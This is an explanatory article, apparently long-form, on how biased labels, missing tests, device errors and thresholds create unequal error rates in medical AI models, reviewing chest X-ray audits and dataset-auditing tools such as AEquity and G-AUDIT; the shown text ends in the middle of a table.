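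Grades still matter a lot in practice, because patients with worse grades are more likely to get a knee replacement. If surgeons considered knees with severe pain and a severe grade, 11% of Black patients' knees would qualify. Using the network's score instead of the grade would raise that to 22%. The researchers call this analysis speculative, since they did not observe how surgeons decide or whether the additional patients would benefit.

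### Patients whom nobody tests

Many models learn from test results, and their developers usually count patients who never had the test as healthy. Leaving these patients out would produce a model suited only to the minority whom doctors chose to test, and reading every chart by hand would cost too much. Many models for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, use a definition that depends on laboratory tests, so an untested patient cannot meet it.

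*Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* distinguishes between the two problems in its title. "Disparate censorship" means that doctors test one group more often than another, which may be appropriate if the group tested more often is at higher risk. "Undertesting" means that they test one group less often than another at the same level of risk. Undertesting distorts the labels only if some of the untested patients are ill.

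The effect of undertesting also depends on whether the undertested group is the sicker or the healthier one. Suppose everyone with a severity score above 5 is ill, and doctors test everyone above 5 in group A but only those above 7 in group B. Between 5 and 7, the records then list group A's patients as ill and group B's as healthy. If group B is the sicker group, its members make up a larger share of patients just below 7 than just above 5, so the recorded rate of illness can fall as severity rises. A model trained on these records may rank sicker patients below healthier ones. If group B is the healthier group, the recorded rate still rises with severity, and the model still ranks patients in the right order.

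The paper proves a version of this for an idealised case in which a patient's inputs fully determine whether they are ill. When doctors undertest the lower-risk group, the AUROC is the same in both groups. But the AUROC depends only on ranking, so the model could still underestimate how many people in the undertested group are ill. Doctors who trust the model can then order even fewer tests for that group, so a newer and larger dataset could be worse than the old one because more ill patients are labelled healthy.

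Chang, the paper's lead author, and colleagues later looked for undertesting in 235,830 emergency visits. They matched White and Black patients by age, sex, complaint and triage score, a nurse's or doctor's rating of the case's urgency. The University of Michigan's *Accounting for bias in medical data* reports that testing rates were up to 4.5% higher for White patients.

That difference is modest. If missed diagnoses rose in proportion, doctors would miss about one in 20 of the cases they would otherwise have found in Black patients, whereas the mildest label bias in Ceccon and colleagues' experiments hid one in five. But matching patients by triage score may have concealed some undertesting if staff rated Black patients as less urgent than equally ill White patients.

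Some of the gap may also come from overtesting White patients. Stempniak, in *White patients undergo higher rates of diagnostic imaging in the ED*, quotes researchers who found that White patients more often had scans and then went home with only a vague diagnosis. They saw this as a possible sign of overuse, though they also worried about missed diagnoses in Black patients. Unnecessary scans that find nothing would not bias the labels, because the patients would count as healthy with or without them. To distinguish overtesting of White patients from undertesting of Black patients, a hospital would have to test a random sample of the patients doctors had decided not to test. The University of Michigan group has also developed a way to correct for the bias in training data, so such records may still be useful.

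### Oxygen readings that are too high

Sometimes a patient has the test but the device gives a wrong reading. A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and estimates blood oxygen from the light that passes through. On darker skin it can read too high, so a patient who is short of oxygen may appear to have enough.

Suppose an oximeter overstates oxygen levels by two percentage points, on average, for patients with dark skin, and a hospital gives oxygen to anyone who reads below 92%. A dark-skinned patient with a true level of 91% shows 93% and goes untreated. If a developer trains a model to predict which patients will fall below 92% on the oximeter, the training data also label this patient as healthy. Adding records from other hospitals with similar devices would add more of the same error. An arterial blood sample would give a better label, but doctors take one mainly from patients they are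 already worried about, and a reassuring oximeter reading makes them worry less.

More diverse data would help if the oximeter reading were only an input to the model. Suppose the model predicts deaths, which hospitals record correctly whatever the oximeter shows. With enough dark-skinned patients in the training data, and some indication of skin tone, it could learn that a reading of 93% in these patients carries the same risk as 91% in patients with light skin. But it could correct only the average error. If the device reads four points too high for some dark-skinned patients and accurately for others, the model's risk estimates for both will still be wrong.

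### Using race to correct for poor data

Few clinical records include skin tone, but many include race. Whether clinical algorithms should use race has long been disputed. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones (2020) warned that race-adjusted algorithms may direct more attention or resources to White patients than to minority patients.

Leaving race out of a model can also bias its risk estimates. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, estimated diabetes risk in about 18,000 adults from a US national survey. A model that used only age and body mass index underestimated the risk for Asian, Black and Hispanic people and overestimated it for White people. At a screening threshold of 1.5%, it would have missed nearly 14% of Asian people who could expect to benefit from screening, and would have screened about 9% of White people for whom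 the costs outweighed the benefits. Adding race and ethnicity removed these systematic errors. Because the survey includes laboratory tests, its diabetes labels should depend less on whom doctors decide to test than hospital records do.

Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, argue that if an input is less reliable for one group, a model that includes group membership can give that input less weight for that group. Their example is family history of colorectal cancer. A blank entry should reassure doctors less when the patient may not know the family's history or nobody asked about it.

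Researchers used data from a study of 77,836 adults aged 40 to 74, recruited mostly through community health centres in the southeastern United States. Black participants were less likely than White participants to report a relative with colorectal cancer (5.9% versus 8.4%) and more likely not to know whether they had one (7.2% versus 4.4%), although slightly more of them developed the disease within ten years (1.5% versus 1.3%). After accounting for age, a family history multiplied the odds of cancer by 1.74 among White participants but had almost no effect among Black participants, with an odds ratio of 0.98.

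Zink and colleagues then compared a model without race to one that included race and let the effect of family history differ between the groups. The race-blind model underestimated risk for Black participants and overestimated it for White participants, and the adjusted model was better calibrated for both. Among the half of participants with the highest predicted risk, the share who were Black rose from 66.1% to 74.4%. The AUROC for Black participants rose only from 0.608 to 0.611, so the adjustment changed how high their predicted risks were much more than how they ranked relative to one another.

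It is doubtful that correcting poor family histories explains much of this improvement. Suppose an affected relative raises a person's risk from 1% to 1.75%, and 10% of people have such a relative but only half of them report it. Those who report it still have a risk of 1.75%, while the average risk of everyone else rises only to about 1.04%. Missing reports alone would therefore leave family history almost as predictive as before. Family history would predict nothing only if many of the reports were false or something else, such as extra screening, offset the inherited risk.

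Missing reports also explain little of the difference in overall risk. In this example they add about 4% to the risk of people with no recorded family history, but the adjusted model put the odds of cancer 38% higher for Black participants without one than for similar White participants. Zink and colleagues attribute this difference to several causes, including screening, access to care and environment. Their results held when they coded family history in other ways, and after they accounted for education, income and insurance. Race seems to have served here mainly as a stand-in for risks that the model did not measure.

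Zink and colleagues acknowledge that the method also depends on a trustworthy label. Many of the diagnoses in their study came from cancer registries and death records. If doctors miss more cancers in one group, a model that uses each patient's race will reproduce that error more closely.

Adding race as an input would have done little to make the cost-predicting algorithm fairer. Black patients cost about 3% to 4% more than White patients with the same score, so including race would have raised their predicted costs by roughly that much. But at the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients.

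## Audits of imaging models for errors by patient group

Audits of models that read X-rays have found clear gaps in error rates between patient groups. An X-ray records illness more directly than an insurance bill does, but the models' labels usually come from doctors' reports, so unequal care could still affect them. Most studies also apply one threshold to every patient. Researchers disagree about whether the models, the labels, the threshold or differences between the patients cause the gaps.

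### Ill patients whom the models called healthy

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained models on MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and ChestX-ray14, and on all three combined. They focused on the label "no finding", which means that an X-ray shows none of the conditions the dataset records. Their underdiagnosis rate is how often a model gave this label to X-rays that had at least one recorded condition. They chose this error because a hospital using such a model to decide whom to see first would put these patients last.

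In MIMIC-CXR, the underdiagnosis rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. It was often higher still for people in two of these groups, such as Hispanic women. The model trained on all three collections also underdiagnosed women and patients under 20 the most, so pooling the data did not remove the pattern. In ChestX-ray14, the rate was highest for men and patients over 80, but the test set had only 37 "no finding" X-rays from patients over 80.

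The audit's margins of error came from training each model five times and testing it on the same patients each time, so they don't account for chance in which patients were tested. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) later estimated that effect. Across groups defined by race and sex in MIMIC-CXR, the highest and lowest underdiagnosis rates differed by 12.2 percentage points. Chance alone would produce a difference of about 1.7 points if every X-ray came from a different patient, or roughly 3.6 points with the paper's typical adjustment for repeated X-rays of the same person, still far below 12.2.

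The groups with more underdiagnosis generally had less overdiagnosis, in which a model labels a healthy patient as ill. Random mistakes would have raised both rates. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues concluded that the models were selectively labeling underserved patients as healthy and might be amplifying a bias in doctors' own diagnoses. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, from 2025, found the same pattern in a newer kind of model that learns from images and text. The model's underdiagnosis rates for women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40 differed by about 20 percentage points.

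### Disease rates and doubtful labels

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, replied that the audit's design could not establish this. They pointed first to differences in age and disease rates. Among women over 40 in CheXpert, "no finding" applies to 7% of White, 9% of Asian and 9% of Black patients. Among women under 40, the figures are 15%, 14% and 21%, respectively. A model that detects signs of age can learn that young patients' X-rays are more often clear, and so become more likely to predict "no finding" even for young patients who are ill. Unequal error rates are then expected if the same threshold is used for everyone. Mukherjee, Shen and colleagues (2022) made a similar argument in a second reply, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*.

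Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, had tested this explanation. They set each model's threshold so that it wrongly called 20% of all X-rays with a recorded condition "no finding". For Black patients, the share was about 23% in CheXpert and 25% in MIMIC-CXR, although the AUROC was similar for every racial group. The researchers then drew new test sets in which the racial groups were equal in size and similar in age and disease rates. The "no finding" gap disappeared in CheXpert and nearly disappeared in MIMIC-CXR. However, the models still detected a smaller share of Black patients' pleural effusions (fluid around the lungs), and in CheXpert the AUROC for effusion was also lower for these patients.

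They also tested each model on the other hospital's patients. Scans of Black patients made up 7% of CheXpert and 19% of MIMIC-CXR, but the gaps on a given test set were about the same whichever dataset the model was trained on. The larger share therefore made little visible difference, though the two datasets also differ in many other ways.

Matching the test patients across groups helps explain a gap in errors but does not remove it from the clinic. If a model underdiagnoses young patients more often and a hospital's Black patients are younger than its White patients, the model will still miss a larger share of ill Black patients than of ill White patients.

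The second objection concerned the labels, which software had extracted from radiologists' reports. In CheXpert, the software's F1 score for "no finding" was only 0.76 out of 1 when checked against radiologists. This score combines the share of the software's "no finding" labels that are correct with the share of truly clear X-rays it identifies. For *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2022), a radiologist read 1,200 MIMIC-CXR reports that the software had labelled "no finding" and agreed with only 64.1% of the labels. Agreement differed significantly by age, with the lowest rate for patients over 80, but not by sex or race. The radiologist read only the reports, so this check could not reveal illness that the original doctors had overlooked.

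Bernhardt and colleagues argued that such labels can make an audit misleading. A model that repeats the doctors' mistakes is scored as accurate, and one that detects illness they missed is scored as raising false alarms. If the test labels are correct, the training labels are too, because both came from the same reports, so the models could not have learned underdiagnosis from them.

This objection is strong against the claim that the models learned the bias from doctors, but weaker against the finding that a gap exists. The audit counted an error only when the label listed a condition and the model called the X-ray clear, and this happened more often in some groups than in others. Bernhardt and colleagues do not suggest that the models were fair, and they acknowledge the argument that the harm to patients could be equally serious whatever its cause. But the remedy depends on the cause. Reweighting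 the data or changing the threshold may correct for different disease rates, but if the labels are wrong, experts must relabel the images.

### Reading race from a scan

A model might also treat groups differently because it can recognise them. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) showed in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* that neural networks can identify patients' self-reported race from X-rays and other scans. Radiologists cannot do this, and the obvious clues explain little of the networks' accuracy. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUROC of only 0.55. On mammograms, the networks reached 0.81, compared with 0.54 to 0.61 for predictions from breast density and age.

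Race may be harder to recognise in other scans. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022), networks accurately identified age and sex from ultrasound videos of the heart, including videos from other institutions. They predicted race less accurately, and did so poorly on videos from other institutions. The networks seemed to infer race from other traits that differed between racial groups in the data.

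Even if a patient's race can be predicted from a model's internal features, the model does not necessarily use race to diagnose disease. Researchers often test for racial information by keeping a disease model's features fixed and training a new final layer to predict race from them. Glocker and colleagues did this with a CheXpert disease model and obtained AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.80. But a network trained only on everyday photographs did about as well (0.77 to 0.79), and even one with random, untrained weights reached 0.67 to 0.75. Neither network had learned anything about disease, so a high score on this test is poor evidence that a disease model relies on race. The researchers also trained a model to predict disease, sex and race together, which had an AUROC of roughly 0.95 for race but was no better at detecting disease.

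If a model did use race, it could shift the scores of a whole group, much as a model trained on pooled data can adjust its scores to the hospital. In MIMIC-CXR, 27% of White patients' scans and 16% of Black patients' scans show a pleural effusion. Suppose a White patient and a Black patient have X-rays with identical signs, which are three times as common with an effusion as without one. A model that used the two groups' rates would estimate a risk of 53% for the White patient and 36% for the Black patient. At a shared threshold of 45%, it would flag only the White patient, although neither group's AUROC would change.

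### Corrections that failed at other hospitals

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked for signs that models use demographic information as a shortcut. They trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR, varying the label, the patient attribute, the training method and the settings. Models whose features revealed more about patients' demographics tended to have larger gaps between groups in how often they missed illness. The correlation was 0.82 for age and "no finding", 0.71 for race and pleural effusion, and 0.59 for sex and pneumothorax.

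The researchers acknowledge that these correlations do not prove the models used shortcuts. For instance, a model that relies on heart size might reveal a patient's age and make different errors for young and old patients without using age itself.

Their attempts to correct the models are better evidence, because they changed how the models learned. Some methods gave more weight to the group the model served worst, and others penalised the model for keeping demographic information. On new patients from the same hospital, both kinds could close a gap of 20 percentage points in missed cases of enlarged heart between the youngest and oldest adults, with little loss of AUROC. However, for "no finding", models with smaller gaps in error rates tended to have larger gaps in calibration.

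Other researchers have had less success with such methods. Zhang and colleagues found that methods designed to equalise error rates did so only by making the model worse for every group. *MEDFAIR* (2022) compared ordinary training with ten alternatives on ten medical image datasets, and none did significantly better. The studies may disagree partly because they used different measures. *MEDFAIR* relied mainly on AUROC, whereas Yang and colleagues measured error rates at a threshold. A method that shifts one group's scores could narrow the gap in error rates without affecting the gap in AUROC.

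When Yang and colleagues tested their models on X-rays from other hospitals, overall AUROC carried over well but fairness often did not. For 16 combinations of label and patient attribute, they compared the gaps between patient groups at the original hospital with those elsewhere. In five combinations, models with smaller gaps at the original hospital tended to have larger gaps elsewhere, and in three more the gaps were only weakly related. Only one of the other collections recorded race, so the race results come from a single new hospital.

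A model whose errors are balanced between groups in one dataset can lose that balance in another. One model, which the researchers had not corrected, had almost the same underdiagnosis rate for men and women in CheXpert. In MIMIC-CXR, the rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women but only 0.8 for men. A correction balances a model's errors for one hospital's patients, equipment and disease rates, and the balance is lost if a change in those conditions affects one group more than another.

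Models chosen because their features revealed the least about patients had smaller average gaps at new hospitals than models chosen for having the smallest gaps at the original hospital. Yang and colleagues report that this difference is highly statistically significant, but they seem to have treated 1,000 resamples of 42 comparisons as independent evidence, so the difference is less certain than they report.

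In Trafton's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, Haoran Zhang, one of the study's lead researchers, advised hospitals to "thoroughly evaluate any external models on your own data." Zhang also recommended that hospitals with enough data train their own models, which is almost the opposite of relying on one model built from a large pooled database.

### Equal ranking, unequal errors

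Error rates can differ between groups because the model ranks one group's patients less accurately, which lowers that group's AUROC, or because it gives one group lower scores overall, which leaves the AUROC unchanged. In this invented example, every score in group B is 10 points lower than the matching score in group A, and the hospital flags patients who score 55 or more.

| | Scores of ill patients | Scores of healthy patients | AUROC | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
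|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40, 60, 70, 80, 90 | 10, 20, 35, 45, 62 | 0.88 | 80% | 20% |
| Group B | 30, 50, 60, 70, 80 | 0, 10, 25, 35, 52 | 0.88 | 60% | 0% |

In both groups, the ill patient has the higher score in 22 of the 25 pairs of an ill and a healthy patient. But the model misses two ill patients in group B and one in group A, and it raises a false alarm only in group A. A threshold of 45 for group B would make both error rates the same in the two groups without retraining. This example also reproduces the inverse pattern in the 2021 audit. That pattern is evidence against random mistakes, but a shift in scores will produce it whether the shift comes from biased labels or from a real difference in disease rates.

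Lotfinia and colleagues tested which kind of gap is more common. Each of their models combined an encoder, which turns an image into a list of numbers, with a simple classifier, which turns those numbers into a score for one finding. They built 117 chest X-ray models, one for each pairing of nine public encoders with 13 findings, such as pneumonia and fractures. They set each model's threshold so that the model detected 80% of positive X-rays in a separate validation set, then used that threshold for all patients.

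The researchers compared the racial groups with the highest and lowest results at each of the two hospitals that recorded race. Some difference between the highest and lowest will always appear by chance, so they estimated its size by redrawing the test patients 1,000 times, keeping all of each patient's X-rays together. When they shuffled race at random among patients, a simpler test that treated every X-ray as independent wrongly found a significant difference in false positive rate 52% of the time, compared with 5% for their test.

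| Difference between racial groups | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a significant difference in AUROC | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
| Median difference in AUROC | 0.060 | 0.034 |
| Median AUROC difference expected by chance | 0.046 | 0.033 |
| Models with a significant difference in false positive rate | 107 of 117 | 54 of 117 |
| Median difference in false positive rate | 0.118 | 0.059 |
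| Median false-positive difference expected by chance | 0.038 | 0.029 |

In MIMIC-CXR, a typical model produced about 12 more false positives per 100 X-rays without the finding for the racial group with the highest rate than for the group with the lowest. In CheXpert, the difference was about 6.

The group with the fewest false alarms often had lower sensitivity too, meaning that more of its findings were missed. In MIMIC-CXR, Hispanic patients had the lowest false positive rate in 89 models and the lowest sensitivity in 61. Among patients under 40, Hispanic patients had a median false positive rate of 13% and a median sensitivity of 50%, compared with 28% and 70% for White patients. In CheXpert, Black patients had the lowest false positive rate in 68 models and the lowest sensitivity in 69. These differences are in the same direction as those in the 2021 audit. However, no model had a statistically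 significant racial difference in sensitivity at either hospital, perhaps because fewer X-rays had a finding than had none.

When the researchers combined all the test patients, 40 of the 117 models did show a significant racial difference in AUROC. But race was linked to hospital in that test, since all 552 Hispanic patients came from MIMIC-CXR and 1,082 of the 1,407 Asian patients came from CheXpert. A difference between hospitals can therefore look like a difference between races in an audit of pooled data.

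Lotfinia and colleagues also found this contrast in nine studies published by other researchers, which covered six types of medical image and gave enough detail to check. At most one of the 34 differences in AUROC between patient groups was significant, compared with 36 of the 49 differences in sensitivity or false positive rate.

### Balancing the images used for pretraining

To test whether training data caused the gaps, Lotfinia and colleagues pretrained 22 more encoders. In pretraining, an encoder learns general features before a classifier learns to detect a particular finding. They used MIMIC-CXR's natural mix of patients for some encoders and a set with equal numbers of X-rays from five racial categories for others. The median difference in false positive rate, averaged over the two hospitals, was 0.089 with the natural mix and 0.096 with the balanced set.

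Balanced pretraining did not eliminate the racial difference, but the slight increase is not evidence that it did harm. When the researchers repeated the same kind of pretraining three times, the largest and smallest racial differences were typically 0.013 apart. The difference changed significantly in only 15 of 78 direct comparisons between balanced and natural pretraining, falling in eight and rising in seven.

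The experiment also provides little evidence about balanced training data in general, because only the encoder's images were balanced. The classifiers, which produce the scores, were all trained on the same pool of images with its natural racial mix. An untrained encoder with random settings gave a median difference of 0.093, which suggests the gap does not depend on what the encoder learned. If so, balancing the encoder's images was very unlikely to remove it.

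The balanced set was also much smaller, with 27,880 X-rays (5,576 from each category) compared with 180,300 in the natural set. Any benefit from balance could have offset a loss from having fewer images.

Even balancing the classifier's data by race might not be enough. If 27% of White patients' scans and 16% of Black patients' scans show an effusion, a dataset with equal numbers of scans from each group can keep that difference, and a model trained on it can still learn to give Black patients lower scores. A fuller test would also balance the classifier's data, with and without matching the groups' disease rates, while keeping the number of images constant.

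### What the AUROC tests could have missed

The models may have ranked patients less accurately in some racial groups than in others, even though the differences in AUROC were not significant. To count as significant, a difference typically had to exceed about 0.082 in MIMIC-CXR and 0.065 in CheXpert, even before the researchers adjusted for testing many models. A model could therefore have had an AUROC of 0.85 for one group and 0.79 for another without the difference being significant.

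The researchers measured this weakness by shuffling race among the patients and then adding random noise to the scores of the smallest racial group. The test detected the resulting difference 25% of the time when the typical AUROC difference was 0.042, and 64% of the time when it was 0.078. Repeating the test in 117 models helps less than 117 independent tests would, because the models share the same test patients. The results make very large racial gaps in ranking unlikely for most of these models, but moderate gaps could be common.

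The study also treated the labels as correct. If a report did not mention a finding, the researchers counted the X-ray as not having it. If the model correctly detected a finding the radiologist had left out, this would count as a false positive. If such omissions were more common for one group, they could create or hide part of the gap.

Within hospitals, AUROC differed significantly by age in 64 of the 117 models, and the false positive rate did in 116. Better training data might reduce these gaps, but label errors may also contribute, since Zhang and colleagues found that labels were least accurate for the oldest patients. AUROC differed significantly by insurance in 59 models, but in none once the researchers compared patients of similar age. It differed significantly by sex in only one of five X-ray collections, PadChest. Of the eight models affected there, seven detected enlarged hearts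 and did better for women.

In tests on skin images, Lotfinia and colleagues found no significant difference by skin type in any model's AUROC or in either error rate. This does not necessarily contradict the large gap in the original tests on Diverse Dermatology Images, because they trained their classifiers partly on images from that dataset. The earlier gap also closed once models were trained on some of those images.

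### A separate threshold for each group

Lotfinia and colleagues suggest that a hospital that finds a racial gap should examine the threshold before retraining the model. They did not test whether separate thresholds would help. The main argument for trying them is that a hospital can change a threshold without collecting new training data, and can change it back if the results are poor. In the example of groups A and B, a lower threshold removes the gap. If the model underestimates one group's risk, a lower threshold for that group is also fair in another sense, because patients with the same true risk would then get the same decision.

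If the scores are already well calibrated, separate thresholds have the opposite effect. In the effusion example, the model's estimates of 53% and 36% reflected the different disease rates. Suppose both were correct, and the hospital lowered the threshold to 35% for Black patients but kept it at 45% for White patients. It would flag a Black patient with a 36% risk but not a White patient with a 44% risk. Zhang and colleagues therefore favour a model with accurate risk estimates and one risk threshold for everyone. They warn that equalising error rates can move decisions away from thresholds that doctors chose by weighing the benefits and harms of treatment.

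The choice thus depends on calibration within each group, which Lotfinia and colleagues did not compare. They also trained their classifiers with extra weight on whichever X-rays were rarer, those with the finding or those without it. This can help a model learn a rare condition, but it means a score of 0.4 does not represent a 40% risk. Their results therefore cannot show whether a lower threshold would correct an underestimate of risk or treat patients with equal risks differently.

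Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues raise practical objections to setting a separate threshold for each patient group. The hospital has to know each patient's group, but people may describe their race differently at different times, and some belong to more than one group. It would also need many thresholds, because four racial groups, two sexes, four age bands and three types of insurance make 96 combinations, each with its own threshold for every finding.

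Many of those combinations would have too few patients for a reliable threshold. If a hospital has only 25 patients with the condition in a group, and a threshold detects 80% of them, the margin of error on that rate is about 16 percentage points. With 400 such patients, it falls to about 4. More patients from small groups would therefore help in setting thresholds, even if adding them to the training data made no difference.

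Setting a separate threshold for each group also cannot always equalise both missed cases and false alarms. If the model ranks patients less accurately in one group, as often happens with age groups, matching the sensitivities can leave that group with more false alarms. Equalising both error rates might then require deliberately adding random errors for the better-served group, which is a form of levelling down.

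Some thresholds can be applied without knowing the patient's race. Lotfinia and colleagues cite a study in which Lotter reduced a racial gap in underdiagnosis by using different thresholds for X-rays taken from the front and from the back. This makes sense if groups differ in how often they have each view, but it may not be enough. When Lotfinia and colleagues compared X-rays of the same view from the same hospital in their own data, they still found significant racial differences in false positive rate in 102 of the 117 models. A hospital considering either approach could choose the thresholds using one set of its patients, then count missed findings and false alarms in another set whose labels experts had checked.

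## Tools and rules for deciding what data to collect

Collecting thousands of records takes much longer than changing a threshold, so developers want to know beforehand whether adding more patients' records would help. Researchers have built several tools for this purpose, and laws and voluntary standards also set out what developers should look for in their data.

### How AEquity chooses between more patients and a new label

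*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) describes AEquity, a tool that helps a developer decide whether to collect data on more patients from a particular group, collect equally from all groups, or predict a different label. It needs only a small sample with equal numbers from each group, such as 512 Black and 512 White patients, and each patient's value for every label under consideration.

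An existing model first turns each patient's record or image into a list of numbers. AEquity then trains an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses these numbers and tries to reconstruct them. It does this separately for each group and label, using more and more patients, which reduces the reconstruction error. AEquity fits a curve to the errors and uses its second derivative, which measures how sharply the curve bends, to estimate how many patients the autoencoder needs. AEq is the base-2 logarithm of that number, so an AEq of 7 means 128 patients and 8 means 256. A higher AEq suggests that the patients are more varied and harder to learn from.

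The developer first compares AEq between the groups under each label. If it differs widely between high-cost Black patients and high-cost White patients, "high cost" may identify different kinds of patients in the two groups. In AEquity, the recommended label is the one with the smallest difference.

The developer then calculates AEq for the groups combined. Under AEquity, the developer collects balanced data if the combined value is lower than each group's own AEq. If it is higher, mixing the groups has made the task more complex, and the developer concentrates on collecting data from the group with the higher AEq.

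### Testing AEquity's advice on labels

Gulamali and colleagues tried the method on data from Obermeyer's audit of the cost-predicting algorithm. Among high-risk patients, AEq differed between Black and White patients by 0.47 when the label was total cost, so one group needed about 39% more patients than the other. When the label was active chronic illnesses, the difference was not statistically significant. A sample of 1,024 patients was therefore enough to pick the label that the audit had found fairer.

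However, AEquity measures how varied the patients with a label are, and it cannot show whether the label is correct. Suppose doctors miss a random quarter of the cases in one group. The diagnosed patients would be as varied as the full set of cases, so AEq would hardly change. AEquity therefore could not detect the undiagnosed illnesses that the chronic-illness label leaves out.

AEq can also differ between groups when the labels are sound. The researchers used it to predict deaths among 47,261 participants in a US national health survey. The difference between Black and White participants was 1.00 for deaths within one year and 0.60 for deaths within five, so AEquity favoured the five-year label. But both labels record real deaths, and they answer different questions. A hospital that needs to know who is in immediate danger cannot switch to the five-year label just because it shows a smaller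 difference between groups.

The survey results also give reason to doubt the advice about which patients to collect. For five-year deaths, AEq was 7.0 for White participants, 6.6 for Black participants and 7.0 for both combined. Under the published rule, the developer should concentrate on White participants, who have the higher value. The researchers instead prioritised Black participants, so either the figures or the rule must contain a mistake. Their new model reduced the gap in AUROC by 0.08, or up to 80%. This is evidence for including more Black participants, but it hardly supports using AEq to choose patients. The comparison also changed the label from one-year to five-year deaths.

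AEquity narrowed the gap more than calibration did, but calibration is a weak baseline here because it normally leaves the AUROC within a group unchanged.

### Smaller gaps in chest X-rays

For chest X-rays, Gulamali and colleagues calculated AEq from 1,024 images and built training sets of 30,000 images, either balanced by race or weighted towards one group. They report that the gap in AUROC between Black and White patients shrank by 29% to 96.5% across nine findings. The table shows five of the nine.

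| Finding | White patients, before | White patients, after | Black patients, before | Black patients, after | Reported reduction in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed part of lung (atelectasis) | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 91% |
| Fluid in the lungs (edema) | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 60% |
| Pneumothorax | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 49% |
| Pneumonia | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 60% |
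| Consolidation | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 29% |

In the first three rows, the model improved for Black patients. For pneumonia, the gap shrank only because the model got worse for White patients, and for consolidation, the model got worse for everyone. Both are cases of levelling down, although the paper counts them as successes.

The gains were much smaller with a vision transformer, a newer type of network. For four of the nine findings, AEquity recommended keeping the existing mix of patients, so nothing changed. For the other five, the change in AUROC for Black patients ranged from −0.007 to +0.013. The widest gap, for pneumothorax, narrowed from 0.074 to 0.070.

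Changing the network had a larger effect than changing which patients were in the training data. Before any guided collection, the AUROC for fluid around the lungs in Black patients was 0.64 with the older network and 0.92 with the transformer. Of the three kinds of error described earlier (bias, variance and noise), statistical bias probably made up much of the older network's error, and the remedy for bias is a better model. For pneumothorax, however, the gap between groups was wider with the transformer than with the older network.

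The paper also reports that AEquity reduced the gap in missed findings between White patients and Black patients on Medicaid by a third, or 19 percentage points. The original gap would then have been about 56 points, which is far larger than the racial gaps in other X-ray audits and needs an explanation.

In all these tests, "collecting" meant choosing from images the researchers already had. A hospital that followed this advice might have to find patients at other sites, where different scanners and disease rates could offset the benefit. Gulamali and colleagues acknowledge that collecting new data can be costly, that correcting a biased label requires expert labels, and that AEquity cannot identify the cause of a difference between groups. They did not test for label bias in the X-rays because they had no better labels for comparison.

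### The Data Bias Profile's three measures

Ceccon and colleagues designed their Data Bias Profile to describe a dataset with three numbers, one for each problem in their experiments.

The first, representation difference, is the advantaged group's share of the data minus the disadvantaged group's. It is about 0.08 between men and women in ChestX-ray14 and 0.72 between light and dark skin in Fitzpatrick17k. The developer still has to decide what the difference should be, which depends on the patients the model will be used for.

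The second, separation difference, is meant to detect label bias. It averages two differences in how well a model's scores separate patients with and without the condition. One is the difference in AUROC between the groups. The other is how often an ill patient in the advantaged group outscores a healthy patient in the disadvantaged group, minus how often an ill patient in the disadvantaged group outscores a healthy patient in the advantaged group.

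In the invented scores from the discussion of thresholds, every score in group B was 10 points lower than the matching score in group A. The AUROC is 0.88 in both groups, so the first comparison gives zero. Ill patients in group A score higher than healthy patients in group B in 24 of 25 pairs (0.96), but ill patients in group B score higher than healthy patients in group A in only 20 of 25 (0.80). The second comparison therefore gives 0.16, and the average of the two is 0.08. Either missed diagnoses or a lower rate of disease in group B could produce this result.

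The third is the measure of proxy features from their experiments, the AUROC for predicting a patient's group from the other inputs.

When Ceccon and colleagues deliberately added each problem to their datasets, the measure for that problem usually rose and the other two stayed fairly stable. The separation difference detected false labels even when the training and test data shared them. But the researchers had flipped those labels at random, which makes them harder to predict, and biased labels can also be easy to predict. For example, the cost algorithm predicted spending about equally well for Black and White patients, so the separation difference might not have revealed the bias. Ceccon and colleagues warn that label bias can easily go undetected when the training and test data share it.

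They also set no thresholds for an acceptable value and say that it may be impossible to tell a biased dataset from one that records real differences between groups. For now, the profile is mainly useful for comparing datasets and deciding what to investigate.

### A search for hidden cues

A model can learn to rely on the wrong cues even when its dataset has enough patients from every group. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*, from August 2026, describes a skin model that associated doctors' pen marks with cancer and raised 40% more false alarms on images that contained them. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the FDA developed the tool, G-AUDIT, to find such cues before anyone trains a model. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works. G-AUDIT extends *Data AUDIT* (2023),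 an earlier method for images, to text and tables.

G-AUDIT gives each recorded attribute, such as age or year of collection, two scores. Utility measures how much knowing the attribute reduces uncertainty about the label. Detectability measures how well a model can infer the attribute from the image or record. An attribute that scores high on both could serve as a shortcut. These are some of the results for 25,331 skin images, where the label was malignant or benign:

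| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
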